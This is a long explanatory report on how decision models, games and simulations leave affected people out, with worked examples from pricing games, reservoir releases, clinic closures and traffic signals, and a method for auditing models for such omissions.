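# Omitted affected parties in decision models and simulations: why people and other agents are left out, and how to check

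## What it means for a decision model to leave someone out

A decision model describes a choice, formally or through simulation, and ranks the options by their modelled results. The simplest kind, the payoff table, lists what each participant gains or loses under each combination of choices. A cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money. Simulations run a description of a street, a market or a building forward in time on a computer, and war games do something similar with human players and umpires.

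A decision model's ranking of options can reflect only what the model includes. The model may omit people, animals or other agents who bear the results of a choice, or it may include them in a way that allows nothing bad to happen to them. In this report, an affected party is any person, group, animal or other agent whose interests the decision could change. A model leaves an affected party out, wholly or partly, when its structure keeps some real effect on that party from influencing the ranking.

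### The parts of a decision model

Decision theorists represent a single choice as a table of actions, states of the world and outcomes. Johanna Thoma uses the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat. There are two actions (move to the boat or stay in town) and two states (the boat is seaworthy or it isn't), and each pairing has an outcome, such as life on a boat with storm damage. Anything that is meant to affect the choice has to be included in these outcomes. If the person has a dog that would also have to live on the boat, this table leaves the dog out, so what happens to it can't affect the choice.

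Choices that unfold over time need more machinery. Powell, in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019), lists five elements: state variables, decision variables, outside information that arrives between one step and the next, a transition function and an objective function. The transition function gives the next state from the present state *S*, the decision *x* and the outside information *W*:

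$$S_{t+1} = S^M(S_t, x_t, W_{t+1})$$

The objective function is the quantity that the modeller wants to maximize or minimize. Most often it is the expected sum of the contributions $C_t(S_t, x_t)$ from the first step to the last step, *T*, which is the time horizon, and the modeller looks for the decision rule that maximizes this sum. Constraints limit which decisions are feasible. A model with several decision-makers also needs a list of agents and the options each one has.

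A party can be missing from any one of these parts but present in the others. In a hypothetical case, a company decides each week how much water to release from a reservoir to generate electricity, and a village lies downstream.

| Part of the model | What it holds | How the village can be missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The releases open to the company | No option includes a warning siren or a slower release |
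| States | The quantities tracked from week to week | The model tracks the level of the lake but not of the river |
| Agents | Everyone who makes choices | The villagers never move their cattle, build a wall or go to court |
| Transition rules | What follows from a release | Water that has passed the turbines has no further effects |
| Objective function | The quantity to make as large as possible | Only revenue from electricity counts |
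| Constraints | The limits that every plan must respect | A minimum lake level protects boaters, and no limit applies to the flow past the village |
| Time horizon | The period over which results add up | The run ends after one year and the riverbank gives way in the sixth |

Correcting an omission in one part of a model may not correct it in another. If a modeller adds the river's level to the states but leaves revenue as the objective, the model will show the village flooding accurately but produce the same release plan as before. A limit on the flow would give the village some protection even if nobody assigned a monetary value to the villagers' losses.

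Omissions also tend to spread from one part of a model to another. Powell defines a state variable as what is necessary and sufficient to compute the contributions, the constraints and the transitions. If neither the objective nor the constraints include the village's losses, and the river does not affect the lake, a modeller following that definition has no reason to track the river.

The row on agents also matters because a model that omits a decision-maker can produce results that don't hold for the people it concerns. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes software that scores a criminal defendant's risk of failing to appear in court. Its developer may guarantee that, with given thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay under some percentage. But a judge decides on release, bail or detention,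 and judges follow the scores only some of the time. If a judge departs from them more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may not hold, even if the software's calculations are all correct. The paper calls this the framing trap, a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

### Two firms and their customers

A small example shows how much a model's result can depend on one missing party. Two firms sell the same product, and each sets a high or a low price. If both choose the high price, each earns 5 (say, in millions of dollars a month). If both choose the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the low-price firm takes the whole market and earns 7, while its rival earns 0.

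This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by undercutting the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. A firm that sets a low price earns 7 instead of 5 if its rival's price is high, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival's price is low. So both firms set low prices and make 4 between them, when they could have made 10. Anyone ranking the outcomes by the sum of the payoffs in the table would put joint high prices first, and might look for ways to help the firms cooperate.

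The model can also include consumers, whose gain is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. In this example, their gain is 3 when both prices are high, 7 when the prices differ and 12 when both are low.

| Prices | Firms' profits | Firms' total | Consumers' gain | Total for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 5 and 5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| One high, one low | 0 and 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
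| Both low | 2 and 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Joint high prices have gone from best to worst. Nothing about the firms has changed: their profits are the same, and so are their reasons for undercutting each other. The firms-only table was correct about the firms, and it would still be a sound guide for someone who wanted to know what is best for their owners. It was wrong as a guide to what is best overall, and nothing inside it could have revealed the mistake. (Adding the columns up treats a dollar to a consumer as worth the same as a dollar to a firm. Whose gains should count, and for how much, is a separate question.)

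The numbers here are invented, but other examples give a result in the same direction. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* has a version of the pricing game in which three firms sell a product that costs $1 to make. If all charge $4, they sell 60 units and earn $180 between them; if all charge $2, they sell 72 units and earn $72. The textbook notes that the game leaves out the consumers' payoffs, and that the firms' failure to cooperate may be the better outcome once those are counted. By its own figures, the price cut costs the firms $108 but saves buyers $120 on the 60 units they would have bought anyway, before counting any benefit from the 12 extra units. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, writing for Econlib, say that collusion usually costs consumers more than the firms gain from it.

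Cooperation between players can benefit outsiders as well as harm them. *Not 'Just the two of us'* (van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2011) compares a price cartel with a group of fishermen who have agreed to respect quotas. Both groups face the same kind of choice, since each member does better by breaking the agreement but all do worse if everyone breaks it. Consumers, however, gain if the cartel collapses and lose if the fish stock collapses. In the paper's experiments, two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets $0. One version adds a third person who gets $0 when both cooperate, $2 when only one does and $5 when both defect. The totals are then $6, $7 and $7, so mutual cooperation gives the lowest total. Another version swaps the third person's $0 and $5, which changes the totals to $11, $7 and $2,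 so mutual cooperation gives the highest. The two players' payoffs are identical in both versions, so they can't show which outcome is best once the third person is counted.

Leaving out the third person can make predictions wrong as well as evaluations if the players care about outsiders, though the evidence on this is mixed. In the first experiment by van der Iest and colleagues, with 176 students, 30.2% cooperated when there was no third person and 18.2% when a third person stood to gain from defection, but the difference was not statistically significant. In their second experiment, prosocial participants cooperated more when a third person would benefit from it, while competitive ones did not. *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014) found that harm to outsiders significantly reduced people's willingness to cooperate if others did. A table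 without outsiders can therefore rank outcomes wrongly even when it predicts behaviour fairly well.

The consumers' column records what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Factory smoke is an example when neither the factory's owner nor its customers pay for the harm it does. The consumers fit this definition a little awkwardly because they are parties to each sale, but they are outside the understanding between the two firms. The harm reaches them through the price, so economists call it a pecuniary externality.

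Externalities and omissions overlap, but they are different. Factory smoke that makes neighbours ill is an externality whether or not anybody models the factory, and an analyst who includes the illness in the calculation has not omitted the neighbours. A model can also omit someone who is part of the transaction, such as a child in a household that the model represents by its total income.

### Five ways of being missing

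A decision model can leave a party out in several ways, and complete absence is the easiest to describe. The five categories below are a working classification for the audit, and a party can fall under more than one.

An absent party is an affected party that no row, variable or rule in the model refers to. Consumers, for example, are absent from the firms-only table.

A party is merged when a model counts it only as part of an average or a larger group, which hides its own losses. Anti-poverty programmes, for example, often target poor households, assuming that poor people live in them. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, in *Are Poor Individuals Mainly Found in Poor Households?*, checked this assumption against nutrition data for sub-Saharan Africa. Roughly three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children were outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half were outside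 the poorest 40%. Unequal sharing within households would produce this pattern, though Brown and colleagues think other causes, including health risks common to rich and poor, also contribute. Whatever the cause, a model that ranks programmes by how many poor households they reach will miss most of these women and children.

An uncounted party appears in the model's mechanics, but its gains and losses do not enter the objective function, so they make no difference to the ranking. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car whose designers have carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians. On a wet day, it drives through puddles at full speed and soaks pedestrians nearby. If the objective is travel time, this is the optimal way to drive, because the model includes pedestrians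 only as things not to hit and has no penalty for soaking them. The soaking is a side effect, a change that results from pursuing the objective but is not measured by it.

A party is unresponsive when a model counts its losses but does not let it act or adapt. In *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture*, Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Shaw (1994) found this flaw, nicknamed the "dumb-farmer scenario", in studies that estimated the damage from warming by calculating how far crop yields would fall. The modelled farmer keeps planting wheat as rising temperatures reduce its yield, while a real farmer would switch to corn, then to grazing, and perhaps eventually sell the land for retirement homes. Leaving out these responses makes the harm look too large, but omissions do not always bias a model in the same direction. Mendelsohn and colleagues proposed inferring the effect of climate from farmland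 values instead, and their estimate of the damage, based on almost 3,000 American counties, was significantly lower. Their method assumed that the economy had already adapted completely to each county's climate, so it leaves out what farmers lose while they are still adapting.

Some models of cooperation have the same weakness. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) criticises an influential account of how people come to punish free riders at their own expense, because it assumes that people who stay out of the group don't affect it. A patient who leaves public healthcare for a private clinic, for example, relieves crowding for those who remain. Including such effects in the model changes the conditions under which punishment takes hold. If the people who stay out benefit the group, punishers come to dominate only when there is some reward for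 staying out. If they harm the group, punishment can persist even when staying out carries a penalty.

Finally, a disembodied party is one that the model represents as a number or a chooser, without the bodily properties that would expose it to harm. Christensen and Sasaki (2008), in *Agent-Based Emergency Evacuation Simulation with Individuals with Disabilities in the Population*, reported that the evacuation models of the time either left out disabled people or included one "standard" disabled person, generally an ordinary simulated person who moved more slowly. Lower speed represents disability poorly. Someone in a manual wheelchair may move faster than a typical walker on some surfaces. A motorised wheelchair takes up more floor and usually cannot go down stairs, a blind person may be unable to use the exit signs, and others may need a helper. A building could therefore pass a test with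 slow walkers even though wheelchair users on the third floor would be unable to get out.

The consumers' column added to the two-firm table overturned the ranking, even though it has some of these faults itself. It groups buyers who can afford the high price with those who go without, and it leaves out their option to boycott a firm or buy something else.

### Wrong numbers and open exclusions

A missing party is different from a wrong parameter. If the firms' profit under joint high prices is really 4.8 and the table has 5, the table has a wrong parameter, which better accounts can correct. But measuring profits more carefully won't reveal the consumers' 12. A fair test is whether changing the existing numbers could represent the party properly. If it could, the model has a wrong parameter rather than a missing party.

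Under this test, the evacuation models leave out the person they represent as a slow walker. The modeller could choose a different speed, but no single speed, including zero, describes someone who crosses the lobby quickly and stops at the top of the stairs. In the opposite case, a model has a column for consumers' gains but gives it a weight of zero. This has the same arithmetic effect as having no column, but it is easier to catch because someone wrote down the zero and can be asked why.

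Leaving people out is different when the modeller openly argues for it. Christensen and Sasaki state that their model does not represent differences in perception or people with several disabilities at once, and that they assume variation in speed, size and the ability to handle terrain will capture whichever limitation matters most. A reader can dispute that assumption, since a deaf person who is quick on the stairs may never hear the alarm, but knows what to dispute and which people the results may not fit. Similarly, a consultant who presents the firms-only table as advice to the firms' owners hides nothing, but would be wrong to use it to support a claim about what is best for everyone.

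To check a model for missing parties, an auditor first reads it to see who is in it and in what form. The auditor then lists the affected parties without using the model, judges how complete that list is, and decides which of the missing parties should count. Next, the auditor tests whether including those parties would change the decision. If it would, or if nobody can tell, the modeller has to repair the model or claim less for it.

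## Why models drop people and other agents

Modellers usually leave people out unintentionally, through ordinary steps such as cutting the problem down to a workable size, accepting a client's description of it, using whatever data exist, taking an average or reusing a model from another setting. Each step leaves different traces, and an auditor who recognises them can guess where in the model to look and who might be missing.

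### Five causes and how to recognise them

Some omissions are necessary to get any answer at all. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work underlies much of modern decision theory, gave the example of a man finishing an omelette his wife has started. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage's decision table lists these three actions and two states, a good egg or a rotten one. He noted that a spoiled omelette would raise further questions, including how to appease the wife, but she does not appear in the table. Savage's outcomes describe what happens to the person deciding, so other people count only as far as that person cares about them.

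Savage called a reduced problem of this kind a small world. It lumps together many states of the full world (the "grand world") and treats some uncertain outcomes as if they were settled. A table for someone choosing between a convertible and a sedan may give the convertible a single value, although its real value depends on whether the buyer gets a holiday somewhere warm and whether anyone in the family falls ill. This is harmless if the average advantage of one outcome over another is the same whichever of the small world's states turns out to be true. For outcomes *f* and *g*, and any event *B* that the small world can distinguish, the condition is

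$$E(f - g \mid B) = E(f - g)$$

where *E* is the expected value in the grand world.

The condition can fail for the reservoir company. Suppose the lake is high in half of all weeks, a full release earns 5, and the company does count flood damage to the village. The damage is 8 when the lake is high, because the river is high too, and 0 when the lake is low. If the company's table has only one value for a release, it uses the average damage of 4, which gives 5 − 4 = 1, and the company would release water every week. But a release is worth −3 in the high weeks and 5 in the low ones, so the company should hold the water back when the lake is high. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms of consistent choice and still break this condition. He thought the danger was remote but could not find a practical test for it.

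A modeller who leaves a party out to keep the model tractable can usually say what would become unmanageable if the party were added back, such as a table with a thousand more states or a simulation that takes a week to run. If adding the party would take only one more column, tractability probably wasn't the reason for leaving it out.

People are often left out of a model because of the client who commissions it, who tends to supply the question, the options and the list of costs. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that people with the power to draw a system's boundaries impose their own priorities on it, sometimes unknowingly. Selbst and colleagues warn their fellow researchers that a social group can seem relevant just because it already has contacts among the software's designers. A model with this fault would include only the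 costs and benefits that fall on the client. Outsiders may still appear, but under names for their effects on the client, such as "demand", "delay" or "complaints". Carol Cohn found an extreme case in the language of nuclear strategists, which described attacks with the weapons as the point of reference.

Missing data can exclude people even when the client wants to include them. Selbst and colleagues observe that the choice of what to represent often happens implicitly, through accidents of opportunity and access to data. If the only river gauge stands at the dam, nobody can fill in the column for damage at the village, and a blank cell usually enters a sum as zero, so unmeasured damage is counted as no damage. An auditor can suspect this cause when a model's variables match the fields of an existing database one for one, or when no institution registers the people left out. Experiments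 on forgotten items suggest that people seldom notice what a list lacks, so the gap is easy to overlook.

Averaging can hide people even when the modeller has measured them. If a new bus route saves 80 households 5 minutes a day and costs 20 households 10 minutes, the average household gains 2 minutes. No household actually gains that amount, and the average hides the 20 that lose time. Words such as "typical", "representative" and "per head" are warning signs, as is any result reported without its spread. The auditor can ask for the same result broken down by group. If the modeller can produce it in an afternoon, the omission came from averaging rather than missing data.

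The fifth cause is borrowing. A model may leave someone out for good reasons in its first setting and then be reused where those reasons don't hold. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap. Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning groups problems by their form, so the same method for sorting cases into two classes may predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee. Its mistakes fall on different people in each setting. If hiring software wrongly passes an applicant, the employer holds an unnecessary interview, but if software for assessing defendants wrongly marks someone as dangerous, that person may stay in jail. A rule for trading off errors that suits the employer could therefore be badly wrong for the court.

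Physical products can have the same problem. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied why light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how they metered and paid for electricity. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. The signs of borrowing are unchanged default values, categories that don't fit the new place, and a justification that refers only to the original use.

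These causes can combine. The evidence for them comes mostly from cases and argument, and nobody seems to have counted how often each one is responsible. The causes suggest where to look for omissions, but they do not settle whether an omission matters.

### Abstraction and idealisation

Every model leaves things out, so an auditor needs a way to tell harmless omissions from harmful ones. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealisation helps. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), O'Neill describes abstraction as reasoning that does not depend on whether some feature is present. Idealisation is reasoning that works only if the people concerned have a certain feature, so it does not apply to any who lack it.

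A rule that everyone over 18 may vote abstracts from income, since it applies to rich and poor alike. The results of an economic model in which every adult calculates perfectly, however, depend on an ability that no human has. O'Neill's other main example is the assumption that people are independent of one another. She tests it on poor women in poor economies, who depend on others and have others depending on them. They raise children, grow crops and take insecure work whose pay depends on distant markets. A theory of justice for independent adults leaves out most of what shapes these women's lives and tends to make them look like defective versions of the person in the theory.

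People can make the assumption without noticing, as O'Neill shows with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own social position, talents or idea of a good life. This is largely abstraction, because the choosers know less than real people do. But Rawls needs them to care about later generations, and suggests thinking of them as heads or representatives of families. O'Neill objects that this takes for granted a family in which one member can justly speak for the rest, so the question of whether women receive justice within the family never comes up. A household model that counts only total income makes the same assumption, which is one way a person becomes a merged party.

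O'Neill (1993), in *Justice, gender and international boundaries*, a later version of the paper, calls abstraction unavoidable and faults fictitious premises, which a theorist can avoid. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between the two is so clear, because one can redescribe omitting any feature as assuming that it is absent. They have a point about formal models. A modeller who leaves the river out of the reservoir model has said nothing about the village, but anyone who uses the total to decide what is best for the valley is in effect setting the village's losses at zero. The distinction still holds if the auditor also applies it to the conclusion, by asking whether the conclusion would follow if the missing feature were present.

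Charles Mills made a more political charge. Mills (2005), in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, objected to moral and political theories that start from a much-improved picture of people and society. Such theories typically portray people as equal and interchangeable individuals, credit them with unrealistic capacities, and say little or nothing about historical oppression and its effects today. The oppressed drop out because the theory has no place for what makes their situation different. Mills called this ideology because he thought the omissions were not random: they suit the experience and interests of privileged groups, to which most of the theorists belong. (Martha Nussbaum has made a related complaint on behalf of disabled people, foreigners and animals.)

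One reply to Mills is that an idealised theory contains no claims about the actual world, so any error belongs to the people who apply it as if it did. The problem remains whoever is to blame, so this reply may not matter much to an auditor, who examines a particular use. Mills had proposed relying on abstractions that avoid false idealisation. Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, argues against this because power also influences judgements about whose experiences and interests matter. A model could contain only true statements and still omit the differences that its makers did not notice.

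We can try both arguments on a model with a disembodied party. Suppose a health authority is deciding whether to close a small local clinic, and its model represents each patient as a chooser who minimises total time. The local clinic takes 10 minutes to reach and has a 60-minute wait, for a total of 70 minutes. The central clinic takes 30 minutes to reach and has a 20-minute wait, for a total of 50 minutes. The chooser goes to the central clinic, and the authority concludes that closing the local one would save each of its current patients 20 minutes a visit.

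The model abstracts from the patients' religion and hair colour, and the conclusion does not depend on them. But the 30 minutes is a driving time, so the conclusion does depend on every patient being well enough to drive and having a car. O'Neill's test leads the auditor to this false premise. For a patient who takes 90 minutes by bus, the central clinic means 110 minutes instead of 70. A patient with a broken hip may be unable to make the journey at all, and another may have a parent at home who can't be left alone for two hours.

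Correcting the travel time is not enough, though, because even if one patient in five has to take the bus, the average patient still saves 8 minutes and the model still favours closure. No travel time can represent a person who cannot travel. Mills's charge also raises the question of who does fit the model. It fits a fairly healthy adult with a car and nobody to look after, who may well resemble the people who built it. The model also treats the poor bus service as fixed, when it may be the result of earlier decisions that neglected the same neighbourhoods. A single false premise could be an accident, but if the waiting times, opening hours and booking system all assume the same sort of patient, the auditor has evidence of a pattern, though not of anyone's motive.

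### From the specification to the person affected

A model can also misrepresent people because its boundary is in the wrong place. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three boundaries, or frames, for software that learns from data. The narrowest includes only the relationship between inputs and outputs, and a developer working within it checks whether the predictions are accurate. A wider frame includes the data themselves, so the developer can check them for bias against some group. The widest includes the people and institutions that use the predictions. In the court example, a developer who stays within the narrower frames can test the risk scores without ever examining the judges' decisions, which determine what happens to the defendant.

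The framing trap concerns people who are already there when the modeller draws the boundary. Modellers can also overlook changes the model causes once people start to use it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple-effect trap. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and their response may change as the scores become familiar. Defendants may also adapt their answers. One risk questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and some people might lie about that. If they do, and the designers assumed honest answers, the scores will be wrong. The score can also change the court's aims. Punishment has several purposes, including deterrence and rehabilitation, and a tool that measures only dangerousness may lead the court to neglect the others.

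The paper raises many of these effects as possibilities and does not measure their size. They suggest that a model may represent everyone correctly when it goes into use but treat some of them as unresponsive a year later. An auditor therefore needs to know when somebody last compared the model with what people actually do.

De Troya and colleagues apply this idea to the documents written before any software exists. They define a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical information about its context and so causes problems when it is brought back into that context. They identify the frame in which the omission occurs, the factor left out, the mismatch this creates between the designers' picture and the place of use, the system's resulting limitation, and the consequence. They study a call for bids from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, which wanted software to match jobseekers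 with vacancies using a standard list of skills. Six of the 17 documents dealt with what the system had to do.

UWV wrote that standardised data would improve the quality of the matches, but it set no measure of quality or minimum standard and did not ask for results broken down by type of candidate or sector. A supplier could therefore meet the specification without checking whether the software worked equally well for everyone. The software might, for instance, work badly for people with a certain job history, which can stand in for sex or ethnicity. The specification allows caseworkers to send the supplier feedback on the matches, but it is unclear whether they will be able to see why the software made them. A caseworker who sees a poor list may not know whether the software or the job market is to blame, and so may report nothing. The developers may then take the lack of feedback as a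 sign that the software works well.

The jobseeker at the end of this chain sees fewer suitable vacancies than other people do. People can't easily complain about a vacancy they were never shown, and the documents neither provide a complaints procedure for the system nor mention anti-discrimination law. The system includes the jobseeker throughout as a profile to be matched, but nothing in the specification accounts for the loss, which makes the jobseeker an uncounted party in the terms used here.

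This case is limited as evidence. Nobody had built the system yet, so the harm is a projection. UWV may already have a complaints office, and the law applies whether or not a specification mentions it. De Troya and colleagues also accept that their method will not identify every factor that matters, and it relies on the analyst to decide which omissions are critical. But the same documents cover privacy and security in detail, so lack of space is a poor explanation for why the client left out discrimination.

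### When a player's own model lacks another player

Sometimes one of the people in the situation has the incomplete model. In ordinary game theory, players can be uncertain about many things, but they all know the list of possibilities. A player who is unsure whether a rival will enter the market gives that event a probability, but a player who has never thought of the rival gives it none, not even zero. Yossi Feinberg, and separately Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, developed theories of games with unawareness to cover this case.

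In these theories, a single situation becomes a collection of games. One is the game actually being played, and the others describe how each player sees it, how each player thinks the others see it, and so on. Each player chooses the best response in the game they see, and expects the others to do the same in the games that player thinks they see. A player's own game may lack some actions or another player altogether.

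Suppose the reservoir company can release water quickly or slowly, and the villagers can go to court. The company knows about the river but has never considered that the villagers might act.

| Release | Villagers' response | Company earns | Villagers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | None | 10 | 8 |
| Fast | Court order stops the turbines | −5 | 1 |
| Slow | None | 6 | 0 |
| Slow | Court dismisses the case | 6 | 1 |

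The company's model of the game leaves out the villagers. In that model, a fast release earns 10 and a slow one earns 6, so the company reasons correctly when it chooses the fast release. The villagers then go to court, because they lose 1 if they do and 8 if they don't, and the company earns −5 instead of the 6 it would have earned from a slow release.

The managers of an electricity grid also need to choose a supplier. A contract with the company is worth 4 to the grid if the turbines run and −3 if a court stops the turbines, while a contract with a gas plant is worth 2. The company expects the managers to choose it. But the managers know about the villagers and know that the company has overlooked them. The managers therefore expect a fast release followed by a court order, so they choose the gas plant.

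The company's incomplete model is the right one for predicting what the company will do, and adding the villagers would give the wrong answer. But the model fails at predicting what will happen or advising the company. Varying the company's 10 and 6 won't reveal the problem, because no value of either represents a lawsuit. A surprise might reveal it. If the grid turns down what looks like the better contract, the company has reason to ask what the grid's managers know. Some versions of the theory also allow a player to suspect that something is missing without knowing what, which would give a cautious company a reason to look further before it opens the gates.

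Such surprises come only from parties that can act. If the people downstream were infants, or the harm fell on fish, nobody would go to court, the company would earn its 10, and its model would seem to have worked. Success in practice is therefore weak evidence that a model includes everyone affected, especially those least able to respond.

### When an omission is a fault

No model can include everything. Savage wrote that looking before you leap in every respect would mean choosing one plan for a whole lifetime, covering every detail and every possible state of the world. He called this utterly ridiculous and said nobody could even plan a picnic that way. Selbst and colleagues, who are much more critical of narrow models, agree that including the whole network of people around a piece of software would destroy the benefit of abstraction. They suggest drawing the boundary to include at least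 one technical and one social element. They also warn that when modellers know too little about a situation, further approximations are as likely to make a model worse as better. Adding a crude column for villagers could give false confidence to a plan that still harms them.

Philosophers of science call a more exact form of this defence the adequacy-for-purpose view. Wendy Parker, who developed it, argues that a model's quality depends on whether it can serve a given purpose for particular users, with their methods and in their circumstances. It has to be close to reality only as far as that purpose requires. The clinic model may be adequate for estimating how many parking spaces the central clinic needs, because patients who can't drive won't need one, but it is inadequate for deciding whether to close the local clinic. On this view, a critic who points out that the model leaves out bus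 passengers must also show that the omission makes it inadequate for its purpose.

A model's stated purpose can justify an omission only if it matches how the model is actually used. Otherwise, a modeller could excuse any omission by describing the purpose narrowly enough, for example, by saying that the reservoir model was only meant to maximise revenue. That description doesn't justify the omission if a regional government uses the model to decide what is best for the valley. Purposes also change after a model is finished. Selbst and colleagues imagine a risk assessment that everyone agreed to use to reduce the number of people in jail, until a local election brought in a government that wanted to use it to keep them there. The auditor therefore has to judge the model against the decision it actually supports, even if its documentation states a different purpose.

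The auditor has to establish what decision or claim rests on the model, and that the decision could affect the party in question. They also have to show what in the model's structure prevents that effect from influencing the result, and give reason to think that the party should count and that including it could change the ranking or undermine the claim. They do not need to prove that anyone was careless or self-interested, because the river will rise just as high whether the modeller dropped the villagers over a missing gauge, a client's instructions or a shortage of computing time.

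## Reading a model to see who is in it

The auditor first makes an inventory of everything in the model, noting what each entry can do and what can happen to it. The auditor works from the equations, code or rules that produce the ranking, because a summary of the model may mention people the calculation leaves out.

Suppose a city is choosing between two traffic signal plans for a junction that 1,200 vehicles pass through every hour. The signals repeat a fixed sequence, called a cycle, which lasts 120 seconds under plan L (long) and 60 seconds under plan S (short). The city's model estimates the average delay per vehicle under each plan and recommends the plan with the lower total delay. The numbers are invented.

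| | Plan L | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Mean delay per vehicle | 30 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Total delay in an hour | 10 vehicle-hours | 12 vehicle-hours |

Plan L results in 2 fewer vehicle-hours of waiting every hour, where a vehicle-hour is one vehicle waiting for one hour. Long cycles often suit drivers because traffic loses a few seconds each time the signals change, and longer cycles mean fewer changes per hour. The model includes pedestrians only as a fixed 10-second phase in each cycle, when traffic stops and people can cross.

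### Making the inventory

A good place to start is the objective function, which usually adds something up. The junction model minimises

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{1200} d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the delay to vehicle *i*. The index runs over vehicles, so the model counts vehicles and not people. The auditor then goes through the other variables, the rules and the constants. Constants are easy to skip, but they can contain assumptions about people. The 10 seconds for crossing is only long enough for someone who walks at a certain speed.

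The names in a model's code can mislead an auditor about who is in it. Ishaque and Noland (2009), in *Pedestrian and Vehicle Flow Calibration in Multimodal Traffic Microsimulation*, found that VISSIM, a traffic simulation program, did not reproduce pedestrian behaviour adequately with its built-in pedestrian model. So they defined pedestrians as vehicles and adjusted the settings until these vehicles moved like people on foot. An auditor who searched their model for the word "pedestrian" could have wrongly concluded that it had no pedestrians.

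The auditor asks four questions about each entity:

1. Can it act? It can if some rule changes its behaviour when its circumstances change.
2. Can it be harmed? It can if the model has a variable that could get worse for it.
3. Does the harm enter the objective function? The auditor traces the variable forward or, if the code is available, makes its value much worse and runs the model again.
4. What body does it have? The auditor looks for size, speed, place, fatigue and need for care, and notes whether each one varies, is the same for everyone or is missing.

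The third question needs care because the total can change even if it leaves out pedestrians' losses. If the auditor lengthens the crossing phase to 15 seconds to suit slower walkers, total delay will probably rise, but only because drivers wait longer. The slower walkers' own losses still have no effect on the total, so the rise doesn't show that the objective accounts for them.

For the junction model, the inventory looks like this:

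| Entity | Can it act? | Can it be harmed? | Does the harm enter the objective? | What body does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | They queue and move off | Yes, by delay | Yes | A speed and a place in the queue |
| People in vehicles | Not separately from the vehicle | Only through the vehicle's delay | Once per vehicle, however many people are inside | None |
| Pedestrians | No | No, as the model has no variable for waiting or injury | No | One walking speed, implied by the 10-second phase |
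| Signals | They follow the plan | No | No | None |

The model merges the people in each vehicle, in the sense introduced earlier. A 30-second wait adds the same amount to the total for a bus carrying 40 passengers as for a car with only a driver.

The model includes the pedestrian crossing phase because it takes time from traffic, but it doesn't include how many people cross or how long they wait. Someone who arrives just as the phase ends waits 110 seconds for the next one under plan L and 50 seconds under plan S. The model would rank the plans the same way whether nobody crossed or a thousand people an hour did.

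The model also doesn't represent pedestrians walking across the road, so it can't show whether they have time to finish. The pedestrian phase lasts 10 seconds, which is enough to cross the 12 metres at 1.2 metres per second, a common assumption about walking speed. At 0.8 metres per second, which is realistic for many older people, crossing takes 15 seconds, so a person would still have 4 metres to go when the phase ends. Lengthening the phase to 15 seconds would give them time to cross, but the model would still leave out their wait at the kerb.

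The inventory shows only how the model represents the parties it includes. It can't reveal a party that is completely absent, because that party leaves nothing in the code to find.

### What the ODD protocol asks, and what it doesn't

For some simulations, the modellers have already done part of this work by describing the model in a standard format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details). Many modellers use it for agent-based models, in which individual people, animals or organisations each follow their own rules. Ecologists introduced ODD in 2006, mainly so that other researchers could understand a model well enough to rebuild it. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the latest version, which has seven elements: purpose and patterns; entities, state variables and scales; process overview and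 scheduling; design concepts; initialisation; input data; and submodels.

The second element is close to the first column of the inventory. Using the checklist in Grimm (2020), *ODD Guidance and Checklists*, modellers list the kinds of entities in the model, say why they included them and, if relevant, explain why they left others out. The design concepts help show who can act. Under "adaptation", modellers describe each decision an agent makes, the alternatives it chooses from and the information that drives the choice. Under "collectives", they describe any groups of agents, which may help an auditor find merged parties.

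ODD is less useful for finding out whose losses count. Its design concept "objectives" refers to what the simulated agents pursue, such as wealth or survival. In a model of farm subsidies, the description might explain how each farmer tries to maximise income, while the government ranks the subsidies by total grain output. None of the seven elements covers who could be harmed by a decision based on the model, or whether that harm would affect the ranking.

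The protocol also makes a model's stated purpose the main criterion for what to include. According to the guidance, a model should ideally include only the entities and mechanisms that its purpose requires. If a city's stated purpose is to minimise vehicle delay, its modellers can leave out pedestrians' waiting time and still follow the guidance.

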